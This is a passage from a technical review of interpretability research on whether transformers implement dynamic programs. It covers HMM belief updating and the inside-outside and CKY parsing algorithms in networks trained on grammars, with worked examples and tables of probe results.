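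Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use finite-window approximations instead of an iterative recursion, even where looking further back would improve predictions. The evidence for a window is strong in the small transformer, where they compared the learned weights directly with the theoretical ones. The evidence for Qwen is more indirect. The n-gram value they patched is a score for each possible next symbol, so inserting it is close to inserting the answer. The correct belief is one step further from the output, and patching it worked as well in the later layers.

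Their mathematical argument for the window also leaves something out. It writes the best prediction as a matrix times a code for the last n symbols:

$$q_{t+1} = G_{t,n}\,\phi_t^{(n)}$$

But the entries of G depend on the belief from n steps earlier, so a network with a fixed matrix is exact only if that older belief no longer matters. Otherwise, the network needs another source for the missing history.

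### Weighing the conclusions

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues gave their network the HMM's probabilities and trained it only on this problem, for 100,000 updates. Qwen had to infer the probabilities from a string, using whatever it had learned from text, so a cruder method is unsurprising. Shai and Piotrowski and their colleagues used a single HMM for each network, so the network could store the probabilities in its weights. Qwen could therefore use a finite window even if a specialised network uses a more accurate method.

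The tests also differ in what they can show. Agarwal and colleagues' entropy errors rule out a very short window on their HMMs but can't distinguish a long window from doubling. Shai and colleagues' probes show that beliefs are present, but not how the network computes them. Only Piotrowski and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues for their small transformer, describe the computation in detail, and in both accounts one layer reads recent symbols directly. The evidence therefore favours the view that transformers often compute and use beliefs, but not the view that they do so by updating the previous belief.

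The patches on Qwen don't test that last step, because they measure the prediction at the same position as the change. In the recursion, a changed belief must also affect the belief at the next position. After AA in the two-state example, the belief in state 1 is 0.919. Suppose we replace it with 0.5 and then let the network read B. The recursion gives a belief of 0.2 and predicts A as the next symbol with probability 0.36. A network that recomputes its belief from the original symbols would still give a belief of 0.559 and a probability of 0.53. Repeating this at several layers would show whether the network ever passes a belief from one position to the next.

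## Parsing tables in transformers trained on grammars

A hidden Markov model produces a string from left to right, so its dynamic-programming table needs one column per symbol. Sentences and computer programs have parts nested inside other parts. A context-free grammar describes such strings with rules that replace one symbol with others until only words remain. Parsing them by dynamic programming requires a larger table, with cells for every contiguous substring. Several studies have looked for this table inside trained transformers.

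### The inside recurrence

In a small grammar for noun phrases, the symbol N turns into N N with probability 0.3, into A N with probability 0.2, and into "book" or "shop" with probability 0.25 each. The symbol A always turns into "old". The phrase "old book shop" has two trees, one for a shop that sells old books and one for an old shop that sells books.

Let α(X,i,j) be the probability that symbol X generates the span from word i to word j. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule that produces it. For longer spans,

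$$\alpha(X,i,j) = \sum_{Y,Z}\; \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \Pr[X \to Y\,Z]\;\alpha(Y,i,k)\;\alpha(Z,k+1,j)$$

where k is the last word of the left part. This is the inside recurrence:

| Span | Symbol | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|
| old | A | 1 |
| book | N | 0.25 |
| shop | N | 0.25 |
| old book | N | 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| book shop | N | 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01875 |
| old book shop | N | 0.00375 + 0.00375 = 0.0075 |

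The two terms in the last row each correspond to one of the two trees. Taking the maximum instead of the sum gives the probability of the best tree, which is the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. If "or" replaces addition and "and" replaces multiplication, the table records only whether a symbol can generate a span. A sentence of 25 words has about 1.3 trillion possible binary trees, but only 325 spans and 2,600 ways to split a span in two.

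Some cells hold positive values for spans that aren't units in the intended tree. For example, "old book" has an inside probability of 0.05 even when the speaker means an old shop. The outside probability β(X,i,j) is the probability that the grammar generates everything outside the span, with X in the span's place. For N over "old book", it is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives 0.00375, half of the total probability of 0.0075, so "old book" is a unit with probability 0.5. The inside-outside algorithm computes inside probabilities from short spans to long ones, then outside probabilities from long spans to short ones.

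### One layer per span length

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer with 2L − 1 layers that runs the inside-outside algorithm on any sentence of up to L words. Each position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that start or end there. Layer 1 computes the inside probabilities of all two-word spans, layer 2 those of all three-word spans, and so on up to the whole sentence. The remaining layers compute the outside probabilities, from the longest spans to the shortest.

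Multiplication is awkward for attention when it averages values, but the score between a query and a key is already a sum of products. In the example, position 1 holds the entries for "old" and "old book", and position 3 holds those for "book shop" and "shop". In layer 2, a head at position 1 attends only to position 3, and its score is

$$0.2 \times 1 \times 0.01875 + 0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0075$$

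The attention score is the value of the new cell in the parsing table. Zhao and colleagues replace the softmax with a rectifier so that the score passes through unchanged. Their first construction uses four attention heads per grammar symbol in each layer. Their second gives the heads information about relative positions and needs only one head per symbol.

A grammar estimated from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-drawn trees, has about 1,600 symbols. For sentences of 25 words, the construction would need about 1,600 heads per layer and 50 layers, while the standard BERT has 12 of each. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads to 15 by keeping only the most frequent symbols and compressing their probabilities. This lowered the accuracy of the trees from an average F₁ score of 78.8% per sentence to 71.3%. The smaller network still needs about two layers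 per word.

### What the trained networks encoded

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues generated text from the English grammar and trained networks similar to BERT to fill in missing words. They prove that the inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions for this task. The generated text also has little or no meaning, so a probe can't guess the parse tree from the topic.

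A linear probe recovered parse trees from the 12-layer network with an F₁ score of 71%, but scored below 41% on the word vectors that enter the first layer. The inside-outside algorithm itself scores only 82%, because some sentences have several likely trees. In a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label, the probe did much worse on the later layers than it did on the real task.

A second probe, a small neural network, estimated how likely each span is to be a unit. It received only the final activations at the span's two ends. The table gives the correlation with the values from inside-outside, on real sentences from the Penn Treebank:

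| Words in span | 12 layers | 3 layers | 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

This is a partial state match because the probe didn't test the separate entries for each symbol. Its target was the highest probability among all symbols for the span, scaled within each sentence.

The results are also evidence that these networks do not follow the construction. The construction handles one span length per layer, so three layers would reach spans of up to four words. The three-layer network encoded spans of ten words almost as well as the 12-layer one, so it must have got this information some other way.

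### Fewer layers, different intermediate values

Two papers from 2026 show that a transformer can process grammars with far fewer layers. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assigns layers to levels of the grammar instead of span lengths. It covers grammars in which every tree has the same height d. If each symbol can have up to three children and d is 6, a sentence can have up to 729 words. Zhao and colleagues' construction would need 1,457 layers for a sentence of that length, while Nandakumar and colleagues' construction needs six transformer blocks and 37 additional feedforward layers.

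Each attention head in the network handles one tree shape. In each block, the head collects a node's children from the positions where that shape puts them, and the feedforward part looks up their parent. The final feedforward layers then work down from the top of the tree to find which words can come next.

The number of heads therefore grows with the number of tree shapes. If each node can branch into two or three children, three levels of branching allow 1,872 shapes and four allow 6.6 billion. The theorem also requires every rule for a given symbol to have the same length. It guarantees only that the network gives almost no probability to impossible next words, which is less than inside-outside provides. Nandakumar and colleagues leave open whether trained networks contain such circuits.

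Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, allow trees of any height. Their network decides only whether a grammar generates a string of n words, by repeating a block of layers about log n times. A lopsided tree can be almost as tall as the sentence is long, so working up one level at a time could take about n rounds. Jerad and colleagues instead cut the tree near its middle, which leaves a phrase and a larger phrase with a gap where the first one was. Repeatedly cutting the pieces in this way takes about log n rounds.

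A phrase with a gap has four end points, and choosing where to cut it adds two more positions. The network therefore needs on the order of n⁶ padding tokens, or 244 million for 25 words if the constant factor is 1. For unambiguous grammars, which give each string at most one tree, n³ tokens are enough (15,625 for 25 words), though the number of repetitions rises to about (log n)². A network that worked this way would store entries for phrases with gaps, which the ordinary table doesn't have.

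### Constituents and their boundaries

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed grammars that are much harder to parse than English. The five hardest have seven levels with three symbols on each level below the root, and their rules replace a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level. The strings consist of the digits 1, 2 and 3, are often more than 200 digits long, and give few local clues about where one constituent (a unit of the parse tree) ends and the next begins. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 12 heads, to predict the next digit, without giving them the parse trees.

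A linear probe then tried to name, for each digit, the constituent that contains it at every level of the tree. These are its accuracies on the hardest grammar:

| Level of the tree | GPT-2 | Relative attention | Fixed attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the digits) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
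| 3 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

The probe also recovered constituent boundaries almost perfectly. It combined activations from all positions, but a second probe showed that a constituent's symbol is stored at or next to its last digit. Training made a large difference here. The comparison with an untrained network is valuable because, for some hidden Markov models, probes recovered the beliefs just as well from untrained networks as from trained ones.

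Attention in Allen-Zhu and Li's models depends mostly on distance, so they subtracted the average weight for each distance. After this subtraction, the last digit of a constituent attended most strongly to the last digits of the nearest constituents before it. Shifting either end of the pair by one digit weakened the attention.

A dynamic program would need one position to read information stored at another. Suppose one constituent ends at position i and the next runs from i + 1 to j. The network stores the first constituent's symbol near i and the second's near j, so position j has to read position i to combine them into a larger constituent. Predicting what comes next requires similar reads between levels of the tree.

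Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that they observe the stored entries and the pattern of reads but can't identify a specific algorithm. There are exponentially many ways to order and prune the computation, and they say it is nearly impossible to identify which one a network uses. They also found only the entries on the correct tree, which they call the backbone. A program that fills the table also computes entries like "old book", which fit the rules locally but may not belong to the tree. Their probes therefore recover something closer to the traceback than to the whole table.

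A comparison in the same paper weakens the case further. In the network with fixed attention, each head takes an equal average over a set number of preceding digits, so it can't single out boundaries. The probe did as well on this network as on the one with relative attention. The fixed-attention network's predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.0011 from the correct probabilities, somewhat worse than the relative-attention network's 0.0004 but better than the ordinary GPT-2's 0.0046. A network can therefore represent the tree without the boundary pattern, though the pattern may help.

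*Physics of Language Models* therefore provides evidence of state match for the correct tree and of close output match. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites that paper and Zhao and colleagues' study as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, but this claim goes beyond what either study measured.

### Attention patterns that vary between runs

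Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so their results don't show how much the attention pattern depends on the random starting weights. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, measured this dependence for a simpler grammar that generates balanced brackets such as "([])". The usual way to process such strings is with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that pick out the last open bracket, as a stack would.

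Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on a test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24.

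They also prove that equal attention to all brackets is enough. The first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth. In the second, an opening bracket adds a vector and its closing partner adds the negative of that vector. After "([]", the square brackets' vectors cancel and only the round bracket's remains, so the network can tell which bracket to close. A network with its attention fixed to be equal got more than 99% of predictions right.

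The proof that very different weights can be equally correct strengthens the earlier objection to reading explanations from attention weights. The objection applies only partly to *Physics of Language Models*, because Wen and colleagues studied balanced brackets, which need a stack but no table, since each closing bracket has exactly one possible partner. Their networks also did much less well on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, so they hadn't learned an exact method. Still, comparing attention patterns with a dynamic program can't establish or rule out that the network runs it.

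### Training a transformer to output the parse

Another approach is to train a network on the parser's answers and see where it fails. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained transformers to label every span of a sentence without running CKY. On the Penn Treebank, the transformers scored 95.6% F₁, about the same as a comparable parser that runs a version of CKY, and were twice as fast.

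This doesn't show that the network learned CKY, because the treebank has no fixed grammar that defines the best tree. Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore generated random grammars with 20 symbols and 100, 400 or 800 rules; more rules make sentences more ambiguous. They used CKY to find the best tree for each sentence, and added training data until the scores stopped improving, at about 200,000 sentences.

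| Rules in the grammar | 100 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the tree (entropy) | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Transformer, F₁ | 98.3% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Same weights in every layer, F₁ | 98.6% | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Same weights and gradient decoding, F₁ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 81.8% |

Ties between equally good trees can't explain the decline, since the network's trees also became less probable than CKY's as ambiguity increased. Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that the transformers don't carry out CKY-like processing. But the scores show only that the networks' outputs don't match CKY's. A network could have the right recurrence and still choose the wrong tree because its maximum is too soft, as happened with Mohsenvand's soft counts.

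The improvements in the last two rows came from making the network more like a dynamic program. Repeating the same weights applies one rule repeatedly. Gradient decoding uses the fact that the best tree is the gradient of the best score with respect to the span scores. Soft-DTW uses the same link between gradients and tracebacks.

Language models also have difficulty writing out the parsing table. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to produce it, and both performed poorly. A network built to match the structure of the algorithm did much better.

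### How the tree emerges during training

Transformers can do better when only the local clues are ambiguous. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used random grammars with three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. A symbol can expand into two or three others, so the tree's shape isn't fixed in advance, but anyone who knows the rules can usually work it out. The task was to predict the last symbol of a sentence.

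The network's loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each step from the grammar. At first, the network used only the last few symbols. The final three symbols might come from a single rule, or the last two might come from a shorter rule after a matching symbol. Each reading allows about two candidates for the final symbol. A network that can't distinguish the two readings has a loss of about 1.21, while one that can reaches 0.69. The loss dropped to the lower level when a probe could read the symbol of the constituent just before the final three symbols. The next drop came when the probe could also read the constituent before that one. The last drop came when it could read a larger constituent, one level higher in the tree, that covers the first nine symbols of the sentence.

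The loss eventually reached the value that inside-outside gives. This is strong evidence that the network's outputs match those of inside-outside, because the gap between a network's loss and the lowest possible loss equals the average KL divergence between the optimal predictions and the network's. The test sentences all had three branches at every node, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

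Parley also traced the computation through the layers. In networks with six or 12 layers, the highest symbol became readable around the middle layers. After that, a probe on the last position predicted the final symbol better with each layer. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second as the outside pass. When all training sentences had the same tree shape, three layers were enough, and each layer added one level of rules. When the shapes varied, three-layer networks never reached the best loss, even after about ten million training steps.

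The division into halves fits inside-outside, but a network that identified the correct constituents by some other method and then used them to predict would show the same division. The probes, like those in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for symbols on the correct tree. An inside-outside table also contains constituents that fit the rules locally but that the outside pass rejects. Finding these false constituents in the early layers, and showing that they lose their influence in the later ones, would be much more specific evidence of a parsing table.

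*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) goes beyond probes by copying activations between sentences in the language model Pythia 1B. It tests constructions such as "what did she buy", where "what" is the object of a later verb, and words such as "any" that usually need a negative context. These interventions locate activations that affect the model's grammar, but they don't change entries of a parsing table. To test for a causal match with the inside-outside algorithm, one could replace the symbol stored at the end of a constituent and check whether the next-word probabilities change to those the algorithm gives for the new symbol.
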